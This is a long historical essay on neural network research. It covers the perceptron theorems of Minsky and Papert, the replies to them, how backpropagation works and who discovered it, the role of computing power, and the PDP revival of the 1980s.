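The perceptrons in the book can compute exclusive-or if one of their detectors covers both points. If each point has a weight of 1 and the detector for "both are black" has a weight of −2, the total is 1 when exactly one point is black and 0 otherwise. So the common claim that Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or is true only of perceptrons whose detectors each cover a single point. Their main question was how much of the picture a detector has to cover.

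### Parity and the idea of order

Two years before the book, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) defined the order of a property as the smallest number k such that some perceptron can compute the property with no detector depending on more than k points. Exclusive-or has order 2. Some properties have surprisingly low order. Convexity has order at most 3, because a figure fails to be convex only if two of its black points have a white point midway between them, and a detector can check one such triple. The property of containing exactly M black points has order 2, whatever M is.

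Parity is whether the number of black points is odd, and its order is the number of points in the whole picture. A picture with three points shows why. Suppose every detector depends on at most two of them. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so any set of weights that works still works after the points are rearranged. Adding up the versions for every possible rearrangement gives a machine that treats all points alike. Its total depends only on the number n of black points, and is the sum of a constant, a multiple of n and a multiple of the number of black pairs, n(n − 1)/2.

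With a formula like that, the step from one count to the next changes by the same amount each time. For parity, the total must go up as n goes from 0 to 1 and down from 1 to 2. The steps are therefore getting smaller, so the total must go down again from 2 to 3. But three is odd, so the total should have gone up, and the machine fails.

Adding a detector that covers all three points fixes this. With a weight of 1 for each point, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple, the totals for zero, one, two and three black points are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The weights must double in size at each stage. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, a chapter-by-chapter reconstruction of the mathematics, restates the theorem for machines whose total is at least 1 for pictures with an odd number of black points and at most 0 for those with an even number. With the 400 light sensors of Rosenblatt's Mark I, such a machine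 would need a detector connected to all 400 and a weight of at least 2 to the power of 399, a number with 121 digits. The detectors in the Mark I had at most 40 connections each.

Minsky and Papert thought that researchers had neglected how much memory and time learning could require. Rosenblatt's learning theorem guarantees that training will find suitable weights if they exist, but it doesn't establish how large the weights will be or how long the search will take. Minsky and Papert found that in some cases, storing the weights would take more memory than storing a list of every figure the machine was supposed to recognise.

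### Connectedness

A figure is connected if it is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert's simplest proof concerns perceptrons whose detectors each cover only a small circle of the picture. It uses four drawings, each of which can be made of three long horizontal lines, one above another, with two neighbouring lines joined at each end.

- If the top and middle lines are joined at both ends, the bottom line is loose and the figure is disconnected.
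- If the left end joins the middle and bottom lines instead, while the right end stays as it was, the figure becomes one long S and is connected.
- If only the right end changes, the figure is again connected.
- If both ends change, the top line is loose and the figure is disconnected.

Suppose the perceptron classifies the first drawing correctly, with a total 1 below the threshold. Changing the left end must push the total above the threshold, so suppose this adds 2. Changing the right end must do the same, so suppose this also adds 2. No detector is wide enough to cover both ends, so changing both adds 4. The total is then 3 above the threshold, and the perceptron outputs "connected" for a figure with a loose line. Any other numbers that classify the first three drawings correctly would give the same result.

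The harder theorem covers detectors that can connect to points anywhere in the picture, but only to a limited number of them. Again, no fixed limit is enough. The required limit grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points in the picture. For a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join up, Minsky and Papert calculated that some detectors would need to cover many hundreds of points.

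Another of their theorems shows this more quickly. A perceptron of order 4 can compute the number of pieces in a figure minus the number of holes. Liu explains that this is essentially all a perceptron of limited order can compute about a figure's topology (the features that survive stretching and bending). A solid disc has one piece and no holes, so it scores 1. A disc beside a ring has two pieces and one hole, so it also scores 1. Only the first figure is connected, so the score can't determine whether a figure is connected.

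An ordinary program can easily decide whether a figure is connected. Minsky and Papert described a small robot that does this by moving over the picture one step at a time, remembering only two locations. They concluded that some problems are serial by nature, so trying to solve them in parallel either fails or requires far too many resources.

### The machines the theorems cover

All of these results depend on limits that Minsky and Papert deliberately imposed. "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory," they wrote. Without limits, a single detector could compute the entire answer and the last unit would just pass it on. So they restricted how much of the picture each detector could cover, trained only the last unit, and allowed no loops that could carry a signal back to an earlier unit.

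Without the restriction on the detectors, 400 hidden units are enough to compute parity. Each is connected to all 400 sensors with weights of 1, and the thresholds are set so that the first unit fires if at least one sensor is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit's weights alternate between +1 and −1, so the total is 1 when an odd number of sensors are on and 0 when an even number are. No weight is larger than 1. The exclusive-or network above is this design with two sensors. Minsky and Papert knew about machines with this extra layer, which they called Gamba perceptrons, but they had no general theory of what such machines could do.

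This makes their few remarks about networks with several trained layers very important. In the closing chapter, which contains interpretation and not proofs, they listed the attractions of the perceptron, including its learning theorem, and saw no reason to expect these to carry over to machines with many layers. They called it an important research problem to examine, or reject, "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem for these machines, or a deep reason why none existed.

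Minsky and Papert presented this as a conjecture, calling it "intuitive" and saying openly that it might be wrong. They had some basis for it. They wrote that perceptrons generally worked well on very simple problems but deteriorated quickly as the tasks got harder, and that larger machines and longer running times seldom helped much. But these were observations about the machines of the 1960s, most of which had one trained layer, and no theorem in the book extends them to other machines. Olazaran thinks that Minsky and Papert worded the passage carefully to protect themselves against later discoveries. That may be unfair, since they did name the problem that somebody would have to solve. But their tone elsewhere made the qualification easier to miss. In the introduction, they dismissed most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value".

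### The replies

Block, a mathematician at Cornell, replied for Rosenblatt's side in his 1970 review. He wrote that no perceptron enthusiast would regard the machine in the book as typical. Rosenblatt's group had studied it first because it was simple, and its learning theorem had encouraged them to try networks with more layers and feedback. Block argued that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". He conceded that work on the larger networks had been difficult, and that no existing perceptron could begin to compete with a mouse.

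He also denied that parity and connectedness were fair tests. People cannot see whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots. The book's own cover showed two winding patterns, one connected and one not, and hardly anyone can tell which is which by looking. If Rosenblatt wanted a model of human perception, these shared failings counted in the machine's favour. This is a good answer for a brain modeller but a weaker one for an engineer, because people can solve the cover puzzle by following the line with a finger. Doing so is a serial process, as Minsky and Papert would have predicted.

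Widrow told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it did nothing. He thought the mathematics good but irrelevant, because his group was already building much more sophisticated machines. Those machines did have a more sophisticated structure, but his group had never managed to train two layers, which was the problem that mattered for the "sterile" conjecture. In a 1990 paper, Widrow and Michael Lehr argued that a unit that can compute only some functions is better at handling cases it was not trained on, and that anyone who does not need this ability could store the right answers in a table.

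Minsky and Papert described the book differently at different times. In 1981 Minsky told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, and that "our book put a stop to those". In 1988, when neural networks were back in fashion, Papert admitted to the hostility described earlier and conceded that the book had been misleading when it suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of connectionism. He blamed the rest on the culture of AI, in which researchers looked for universal mechanisms and so took a study of what one machine could do as proof that all neural networks were bad. He also said that more than half of the book consisted of findings in favour of perceptrons. The results on convexity and counting partly support him. But Papert had a reputation to protect, and a reader of the introduction would not have guessed that he and Minsky favoured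 perceptrons.

Minsky and Papert reissued the book in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue. They did not withdraw their conjecture about multilayer networks, and they discussed backpropagation, the method that had supposedly refuted it.

### How backpropagation works

Widrow, Rosen and Rosenblatt could not work out how much each hidden unit contributed to a network's error. The output unit's error is easy to see, but a hidden unit has no correct answer to compare its output with. Backpropagation solves this problem by passing the output error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward.

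The early machines could not do this because their units were either on or off. If a hidden unit's total is 0.3 and its threshold is 0.5, slightly increasing a weight does not change the output, so the trainer cannot tell whether the change was in the right direction. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams replaced the on-off switch with a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so that every small change in a weight causes a small change in the output. The curve's slope at any point is the unit's output multiplied by 1 minus that output.

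An example network has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. The input is 1, the weight into the hidden unit is 0, and the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit is 2. The output unit subtracts a fixed threshold of 1. The desired output is 1.

1. The signal goes forward. The hidden unit's total is 0, which the curve turns into 0.5. The output unit's total is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the output is also 0.5.
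2. The output is 0.5 too low. Multiplying this error by the slope of the curve, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives the output unit an error signal of 0.125.
3. The signal goes back through the weight of 2, which makes it 0.25. Multiplying by the hidden unit's slope, also 0.25, gives the hidden unit an error signal of 0.0625.
4. Each weight changes by the error signal of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the value that came through it. The second weight grows by 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625, and the first by 0.0625 × 1 = 0.0625.

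On the next run the output is about 0.516, a little closer to 1. The trainer repeats this thousands of times with many examples, usually with a different step size. With several output units, a hidden unit adds up the signals from all of them, and with more hidden layers, the signals continue backwards in the same way. The backward pass needs about as much computing as the forward pass, however many weights there are.

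### Who found it

Rosenblatt had the name and the basic intuition for backpropagation in 1962, but no quantitative theory and no smooth units. Engineers in control theory, who work out how to steer systems such as aircraft, used very similar mathematics in the 1950s and 1960s. Yann le Cun later wrote that one could almost credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin with discovering backpropagation.

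Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, saw the connection with neural networks in the early 1970s. He told Olazaran that around 1970 or 1971 he took the idea to Minsky as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky found it unpromising. Minsky's own recollection supports this account. He brought up Werbos when Olazaran asked him about something else, and remembered the idea as trivial and impractical. He thought it needed too many repetitions, and he expected it to get stuck at settings that no small change could improve, even though better ones existed elsewhere.

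Werbos's examiners thought that applying backpropagation to neural networks was not substantial enough for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis applied the method to forecasting instead, and its first use was in a model of nationalism and social communication. A paper he presented in 1981 again suggested using it for neural networks, but had little effect.

David Parker in the United States and le Cun in France published similar methods in 1985. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams followed in 1986, and people adopted their version. Werbos suspected that his idea had reached them by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he had not heard of Werbos until well after publication. Nobody has shown otherwise, and since several people found the method separately, there is little reason to suspect it.

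### What it refuted

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge. This is true if the challenge was to show that training several layers was worth attempting. Their networks learned exclusive-or, parity and other functions that no single trained unit can compute from the raw inputs, and in their experiments the method almost always found a solution. Minsky and Papert were wrong to predict that extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile".

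Backpropagation did not refute Minsky and Papert's theorems. A perceptron with limited detectors still cannot compute parity, and backpropagation avoids this limit by training a different kind of machine. Rumelhart and his colleagues also did not supply the powerful learning theorem that the 1969 passage had mentioned. Rosenblatt's rule always finds suitable weights for a single layer if they exist, but backpropagation sometimes fails to find them, as its inventors acknowledged.

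Minsky and Papert concentrated on this gap in their 1988 epilogue. They described backpropagation as merely one way to follow a slope downhill, and warned that such methods work less well on larger problems. One of their examples was a network that needed 2,825 passes through the 16 possible patterns, or 45,200 trials, to learn parity for only four inputs. They said nobody could tell whether this was a good or bad result without a theory of why it took so long. Minsky told Olazaran that in the 1960s "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials.

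Minsky and Papert were right that the proofs were missing, but they overestimated how much that would matter. Networks with many layers later handled problems far larger than four-input parity, without the guarantee the two men had wanted first.

In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky still called it a "false rumor" that a different training method had overcome the limits. He said that layered networks without loops could not learn to count the objects in a picture. This is too strong for pictures of a fixed size, since a layered network can compute any function of a fixed number of inputs. The claim is more defensible for pictures of increasing size, because a network with a fixed number of units and no loops cannot keep counting correctly as the pictures get larger. Léon Bottou, a machine learning researcher, thinks there is still something to learn from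 Minsky and Papert. In his *Foreword* to a 2017 reissue of the book, he asked what they had understood that each generation of neural network researchers had missed, rather than whether the book had killed perceptron research.

### Did the book end the research?

People still repeat versions of the familiar story that *Perceptrons* proved neural networks useless and researchers gave them up. The online course chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* carefully separates the theorems from the false conclusions people drew from them, but blames those conclusions for the loss of more than a decade of progress.

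Neural network research was already declining before the book came out, so the book did not cause the decline alone. In March 1965 the SRI group was still asking the Air Force for money to study networks, in a proposal that began with the achievements of the previous four years (Duda and Nilsson 1965, *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements*). Within about a year, that group and Widrow's had both left the field, and only Rosenblatt's remained when the book appeared.

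The book's arguments were old by 1969. Minsky had been debating with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and in a 1961 survey he wrote that networks like Rosenblatt's could probably never learn to recognise figures made of two separate parts, which is the connectedness problem. The proof took much longer, but the 1967 paper already contained the main results on parity and connectedness. Minsky also consulted for the SRI group a couple of times, and Charles Rosen, who led it, complained that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". So Minsky may well have influenced people who left the field before 1969, although their own failures also gave them reason to leave.

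The book probably had more effect on people who had not yet started working on neural networks. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on them while teaching at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered indifference and hostility from Minsky and Papert. Minsky's explanation was that the book was "too good". He said that he and Papert had spent an extra year on it and proved all the easy conjectures, which left nothing for a student to begin with.

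## Would neural networks have worked with more computing power?

Some people attribute the exclusion of neural networks to slow computers rather than to theorems or funding. In *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* (Wenz, 2017), Patrick Winston, whose 1977 textbook had left neural networks out, said there were "no impressive results until computers grew up", which he thought had happened only in the previous ten years. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Minos, told Wenz that the main reason was that nobody in the 1960s could work out how to train networks with several layers.

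Each man's explanation reflects well on him, so both are worth checking against the actual machines. Nilsson is right about the 1960s, while Winston is closer to the truth about the years from about 1989 to 2012, when researchers had a good training method but could not yet use it on large problems.

### How large the networks were

The usual measure of a network's size is its number of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt's Mark I had 512, with eight outputs, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. SRI's Minos had 6,600, because each of its 100 inputs connected to 66 trainable units. Olazaran calls Minos the biggest machine of the early period.

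Two decades later, *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described NETtalk, which learned to turn written English into speech. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and colleagues built systems that read handwritten digits, starting with the postal codes described in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had 60 million weights, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by Alex Krizhevsky and his co-authors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but Meta did for Llama 3.1, its largest language model of 2024.

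| System | Date | Adjustable weights | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I Perceptron | Late 1950s | 512 | Simple shapes |
| Minos | Early 1960s | 6,600 | 75 slides of map symbols (in one test) |
| NETtalk | 1987 | 18,629 | 1,000 common English words |
| Bell Labs postal code reader | 1989 | 9,760 | 7,291 digits |
| Bell Labs LeNet-5 | 1998 | About 60,000 | 60,000 digits |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 1.2 million images |
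| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | About 15 trillion words and word fragments |

Minos was about a third the size of NETtalk and two thirds the size of the 1989 digit reader, so its size does not explain why it disappointed its builders. In an early test, the SRI group showed it 75 slides of military map symbols, five slightly shifted or rotated copies of each of 15 symbols. After 75 passes, Minos was still making about five errors per pass when a projector fault ended the run. The group counted errors only on the training slides, which are easier to sort than new ones.

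The Bell Labs network differed from Minos in two important ways. LeCun's group trained all the network's layers with backpropagation, while the SRI group could train only one layer. LeCun's group also used convolution, applying the same small set of weights to every part of an image so that the network could detect a stroke wherever it appeared. As a result, the network needed only 9,760 weights for its 64,660 connections.

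Poor hardware slowed the SRI group. Charles Rosen told Olazaran that at first they had no computer on which to simulate a network, so they "had to build right from scratch all the bits and pieces". They tried to store weights by electroplating, then switched to magnetic cores. To prepare each picture, they used 100 lenses and 100 photographic masks. A digital computer arrived only in June 1964, about a year and a half before the last contract ended. Rosenblatt also used magnetic cores in his Tobermory perceptron, one for each weight. Each core could hold about a hundred different values, according to the Computer History Museum's *Tobermory Perceptron Analog Core Memory*.

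But more hardware did not always give better results. Widrow took the Adaline, a tiny machine with a single trainable neuron, to Cornell and solved a small problem on it in front of Rosenblatt and his students. They then tried the same problem on the Mark I, which filled several racks, and "had a hell of a time". Widrow blamed the random wiring of the Mark I's first layer, which he thought broke up any structure in the picture. He may have embellished the story, but the SRI group also rejected random wiring.

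### What the fastest computer of 1969 could have trained

Control Data's CDC 7600 was the world's fastest computer from 1969 until the Cray-1 appeared in 1976, according to Microsoft Research's *CDC 7600*. A label on the first one, now in the Computer History Museum's *7600 supercomputer section*, lists its speed as 36 million operations per second and its price as $5.1 million. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* has the figures needed to calculate how long this machine would have taken to train AlexNet.

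1. AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps for each image. Each step is two operations, and the backward pass roughly triples the work, which makes 4.5 billion operations per image.
2. Krizhevsky ran through the 1.2 million images 90 times. OpenAI puts the total at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and aims to be right within a factor of two or three.
3. Dividing 4.7 × 10¹⁷ by 36 million gives 1.3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 414 years.

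A laboratory that started in 1969 would finish in about 2383 if its CDC 7600 always ran at top speed. The IT History Society puts the machine's real speed at about 10 million operations per second on carefully prepared programs, which makes the wait nearly 1,500 years. The weights would not have fitted in memory either, because they take up 240 million bytes at four bytes each and the CDC 7600 had 4 million.

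Better algorithms would have shortened training on the CDC 7600, but not by enough. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training a network to match AlexNet took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. With the 2019 methods, the CDC 7600 would still have needed more than nine years at top speed. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in five or six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed about 44,000 times that of the CDC 7600.

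By contrast, a computer available in 1969 was already fast enough to train the 1989 network that read handwritten postal codes. Counted in the same way, the network's 64,660 connections need about 388,000 operations for each digit. LeCun's group trained it on 7,291 digits, each shown 23 times, for a total of about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations. The CDC 7600 could have done this in half an hour at top speed, or in under two hours at the more realistic speed.

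This does not mean that anybody could have done it then. They would have needed backpropagation, convolution, several thousand labelled digits and the computer. The first CDC 7600 went to Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and cost about a hundred times what the Office of Naval Research could give to a project.

### What slow computers do not explain

Computers kept getting faster during the years when neural networks lost their standing. OpenAI estimated the computing used to train well-known learning systems and found that it doubled about every two years from the perceptron in 1959 until 2012, with little difference between periods of enthusiasm and AI winters. The older estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, but that is small compared with the total growth of about a hundred-millionfold. If slow computers had been the main obstacle, networks should have looked more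 promising in 1975 than in 1960.

Marshall Yovits, who had supported Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that building a large perceptron would have been pointless, because Rosenblatt's group had already shown that the device worked in a simple way and did not seem to have a future. He did not dismiss hardware completely, though, adding that this was before VLSI, the technology that puts huge numbers of transistors on one chip. Slow computers also played a part when Minsky dismissed backpropagation as needing too many repetitions, because they made a good method look worse than it was. But Widrow and Nilsson did not have a method like backpropagation in the mid-1960s.

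Researchers were also short of data. The Bell Labs group could start on digits in the mid-1980s because the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes, supplied examples. No collection of labelled photographs on the scale of ImageNet's 1.2 million existed until about 2009, so researchers with a faster computer in 1990 would have had little to train a network on. Even with ImageNet, AlexNet had about 50 weights for every image, and its designers needed a technique to stop it from memorising the training set.

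IBM's work on speech recognition, which Communications of the ACM also describes, shows what a rich company could do about both shortages. In the 1970s, IBM wanted new uses for its large computers. Fred Jelinek's group there built a statistical model, not a neural network, that used the likelihood of one word following another to guess what a speaker had said. The model needed a huge amount of English text, and the group found most of it in 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had made machine-readable while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. IBM could wait for faster computers, but few neural network researchers had an employer that could do the same.

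Symbolic AI was also short of computing power, but it kept its place in the textbooks. At Stanford's AI laboratory in the late 1970s, Hans Moravec built a robot cart that used a camera to find obstacles. It moved about a metre at a time, then stopped for ten or fifteen minutes while a computer processed the images. In 1979 it crossed a room full of chairs in about five hours. This slowness did not lead researchers to exclude computer vision or planning from AI.

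Some of the shortage came from unequal access to computers. ARPA's money gave symbolic researchers and their students what Olazaran calls "privileged access" to digital computers, so a neural network researcher in 1963 might truthfully have said there was not enough computing power while a colleague at MIT was running programs every day.

### A trillion elements

In his 1993 textbook *Essentials of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg objected to neural networks partly because of the scale they might need. He wrote that the approach "will be in serious difficulty if we need 10¹² thresholding elements!" He also objected that networks had no declarative basis, meaning that nobody could read off what a network knew as a list of statements. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, found the passage when he reread his old AI textbooks to see whether neural network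 researchers had reason to feel badly treated. Wooldridge (2022) reports that the book explained simple networks clearly but gave no algorithm for training them.

He was right about the computers of his time. If each of the 10¹² elements had 1,000 connections, fewer than neuroscientists usually assume for a brain cell, using the network once would take 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. The fastest computer in the world in June 1993, a Thinking Machines CM-5 at Los Alamos, achieved about 60 billion operations per second, so it would have needed about nine hours for a single answer, and training would have been infeasible.

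Ginsberg overestimated how many elements a network needs to be useful. A trillion was towards the top of the range that people then gave for the number of neurons in a human brain (later counts found about 86 billion), and a useful network can have far fewer. AlexNet had 500,000. A language model has hundreds of billions of weights, but a weight corresponds to a connection, not an element, so even these models are far smaller than the network Ginsberg had in mind. Wooldridge is right that Ginsberg, like many others, also failed to anticipate the effect of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

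### Moravec, Sutton and Hooker

Moravec drew the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. In a 1976 essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, he argued that AI was failing mainly because its computers were far too weak. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he calculated how much power they would need, starting with the retina. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each updated about ten times a second. He estimated that a program needs at least 100 instructions to compute each update, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. Since the brain is about 100,000 times as large, he concluded that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and he expected cheap computers to reach this in the 2020s.

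Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In 2022 a graphics card that cost about $1,600 could do up to 8 × 10¹³ operations per second. His comparison with the brain is much less certain, because it assumes that the rest of the brain works like the retina. Joe Carlsmith reviewed several ways of making the estimate for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, and thought that anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second might be enough. Moravec was also estimating the computing power needed to run a mind, whereas neural networks had mostly lacked the power needed for training. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1, which would take about 12,000 years at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second.

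In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from rewards), argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. He advised them to rely instead on search and learning, general methods that can use more and more computing and eventually work better. His examples include chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly through large-scale search, and speech recognition, where statistical methods like Jelinek's beat programs built on knowledge of words and sounds.

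By Sutton's standard, Minsky and his colleagues were wrong to set learning aside in the 1960s. But Sutton's lesson is about the long run. Anyone who bet on learning in 1965 would have waited about twenty years for a good way to train several layers and almost fifty for AlexNet. It is hard to blame a funding agency for not waiting that long.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people had built convolution into image networks because they understood something about images, and that the networks also depended on data people had collected and labelled. AlexNet fits this objection well, since its first five layers were convolutional. The language models that followed support Sutton better, because much of their improvement came from training similar designs on more text with more computing power. But in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh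 Patel, Sutton said that language models might not be a clear case of his lesson, because they take in an enormous amount of human knowledge through their training text.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. An ordinary processor carries out a few instructions at a time and loses time fetching numbers from memory, whereas a neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications at once. Graphics chips can do this because video games need it too. Hooker observed that researchers had the main ingredients of deep learning by 1989 but had to wait for chips designed for another purpose.

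This account is convincing for the years between the Bell Labs reader and AlexNet. It also fits the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which "Attention Is All You Need" presented in 2017 as easier to run in parallel than earlier designs. It fits the 1960s less well, because Hooker's lottery requires a good idea that lacks only a suitable machine, and Widrow, Rosen and Rosenblatt lacked the idea. "Lottery" also makes the outcome sound more accidental than it was, since ARPA had chosen which laboratories would get computers. After 2012, companies such as Google designed chips specifically for neural networks. Hooker worried that such chips would make it harder for the next unfashionable idea to get a fair trial.

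### How much came from algorithms?

According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, better algorithms cut the cost of reaching AlexNet's level by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, while Moore's law alone would have cut it by a factor of 11. But this comparison leaves out the growth in spending. Over roughly the same period, the computing used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000, because developers bought many more chips and ran them for longer.

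Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They still concluded that growth in computing had contributed more to the overall improvement. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the gain from algorithms appears only at large scale. The switch to transformers, for example, helps more as the amount of computing grows. If so, there is no fixed answer to how much algorithms and computing each contributed, because some of the best algorithms were of little use until enough computing was available.

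These estimates compare how much computing different methods need to reach the same result. They don't apply to the step from Minos to backpropagation, because a machine with one trained layer like Minos's could not have reached AlexNet's result with any amount of computing.

### What was reasonable at the time

It was reasonable to stop building neural networks in the mid-1960s, because faster computers would not have given researchers a method for training several layers. Funding agencies in 1965 also had better evidence for symbolic AI than for neural networks.

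Treating the approach as finished was much less reasonable. Nobody had properly tested Minsky and Papert's conjecture about multilayer networks, and a student who had read about it in a textbook might have tried something new when computers became cheap. By 1993 there was also evidence against Ginsberg's pessimism, since LeCun's group had trained the 1989 digit reader in three days on a workstation. In 1996 NCR began to sell cheque-reading machines that used the Bell Labs technology. These were small tasks, so it was still fair to doubt that networks would ever handle large ones.

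Wooldridge does not think neglecting neural networks was "necessarily unreasonable", unless the critics were proposing something hopelessly impractical instead. Some were, although nobody could have been sure of it then. In 1968 Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million might be enough for very great intelligence. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, has since collected many millions of facts and rules, largely by hand, without producing a machine with general common sense. Minsky's estimate, which had looked feasible, and Ginsberg's, which had not, were both wrong.

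## Did the revival of the 1980s bring neural networks back into AI?

The revival brought neural networks only partly back into AI. The people behind it came largely from engineering, physics and psychology, and most of their conferences, journals and societies grew up outside AI. AI textbooks began to cover networks again in the 1990s, but as one method of learning among several.

The revival started small, with a meeting that Hinton and James Anderson organised in La Jolla, California, in 1979. Both had worked on networks through the 1970s, and Anderson told Olazaran that many people were doing similar work without knowing about each other. Smaller meetings followed about once a year until 1984, and the computer scientist Jerome Feldman remembered them as "a small kind of revolutionary cell". He also recalled that the organisers had hesitated to invite him in 1979 because they knew him as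 a very traditional computer scientist, so by then network researchers and traditional computer scientists were wary of each other.

### Why "parallel distributed processing"?

In December 1981 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland agreed with Hinton to write a book about network models. They expected it to take six months, but it took four years and filled two volumes. Hinton soon stepped back from organising it, leaving Rumelhart and McClelland to put together *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), with chapters by 16 people who became known as the PDP group.

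When the group began meeting at the University of California, San Diego, in January 1982, its first task was to name its models, and it chose "parallel distributed processing". "Parallel" meant that many units work at the same time. "Distributed" meant that a pattern of activity across many units stands for a thing, and that no central unit is in control. The existing term "associative memory" was too narrow because the group was studying general processing systems, not only memories. Rumelhart and McClelland do not explain why they passed over "neural networks", but the first chapter hints at a reason when it says that the models' likeness to the brain was not their main appeal, because the group's members were cognitive scientists who wanted to explain how people think.

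Most of the contributors worked outside the old centres of AI. Only four of the 16 were in departments of computer or information science. None listed an address at MIT or Stanford, and two of the three at Carnegie Mellon were in psychology. The members had trained in physics, mathematics, neuroscience and molecular biology as well as psychology and computing, and they included Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The main funders were a private foundation and the Office of Naval Research, which had earlier funded Rosenblatt's perceptron.

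Unlike Rosenblatt, the group claimed a place in AI. Rumelhart and McClelland mainly hoped to give psychologists an alternative to the models of the previous decade. But they also saw themselves as studying "methods for artificial intelligence" and wanted AI researchers to read the book.

In the first chapter, the PDP group asks why people are smarter than machines. The usual answer in AI was that computers lacked the right program. The group thought this was partly true, but argued that the brain also has a kind of machinery suited to tasks that require combining many weak clues. In one of their examples, a 1980 experiment, people heard a sound halfway between "to" and "the". They tended to hear it as "to" before "drive" and as "the" before "joke". The later word determined how they heard the earlier one, even though the earlier word would normally help to identify the later one. A program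 that finishes identifying each word before starting the next can't do this.

The group also used an argument about speed that Feldman and Dana Ballard had made in 1982. A nerve cell takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person recognises a face in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row, whereas AI programs of the period needed millions, so the brain must do many things at once. This is a strong argument for parallel processing but a weaker one for neural networks, since a parallel machine could also apply thousands of written rules at the same time.

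Rumelhart and McClelland accepted that people reason in steps, writing that over seconds or minutes thought has a "distinctly sequential character". They compared their work to subatomic physics, which describes what goes on inside atoms without implying that atoms don't exist. On this view, symbolic AI still had a place, but a lesser one than before, because its symbols and rules were only approximate, and not always adequate, descriptions of what networks of units do.

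### Conferences and money of their own

Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, researchers at MIT's management school whom Olazaran cites, estimated that the new field grew from about 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Attendance at its meetings also rose.

| Meeting | Organiser | People attending |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, 1985 | American Institute of Physics | 60 |
| Snowbird, Utah, 1986 | American Institute of Physics | 160 |
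| San Diego, June 1987 | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | 1,500 |
| Denver, late 1987 | IEEE | About 750 |
| International Conference on Neural Networks, 1988 | IEEE | 2,200 |

Widrow went to Snowbird in 1986 after two decades in signal processing. When a speaker mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963, Widrow put up his hand and introduced himself, because nobody there had recognised him.

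The Denver meeting was the first Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, now known as NeurIPS and one of the largest AI conferences. Its 1987 title added "Natural and Synthetic" and did not mention artificial intelligence. The International Neural Network Society, also founded in 1987, had 3,500 members by 1989, and at least five specialist journals appeared between 1988 and 1990.

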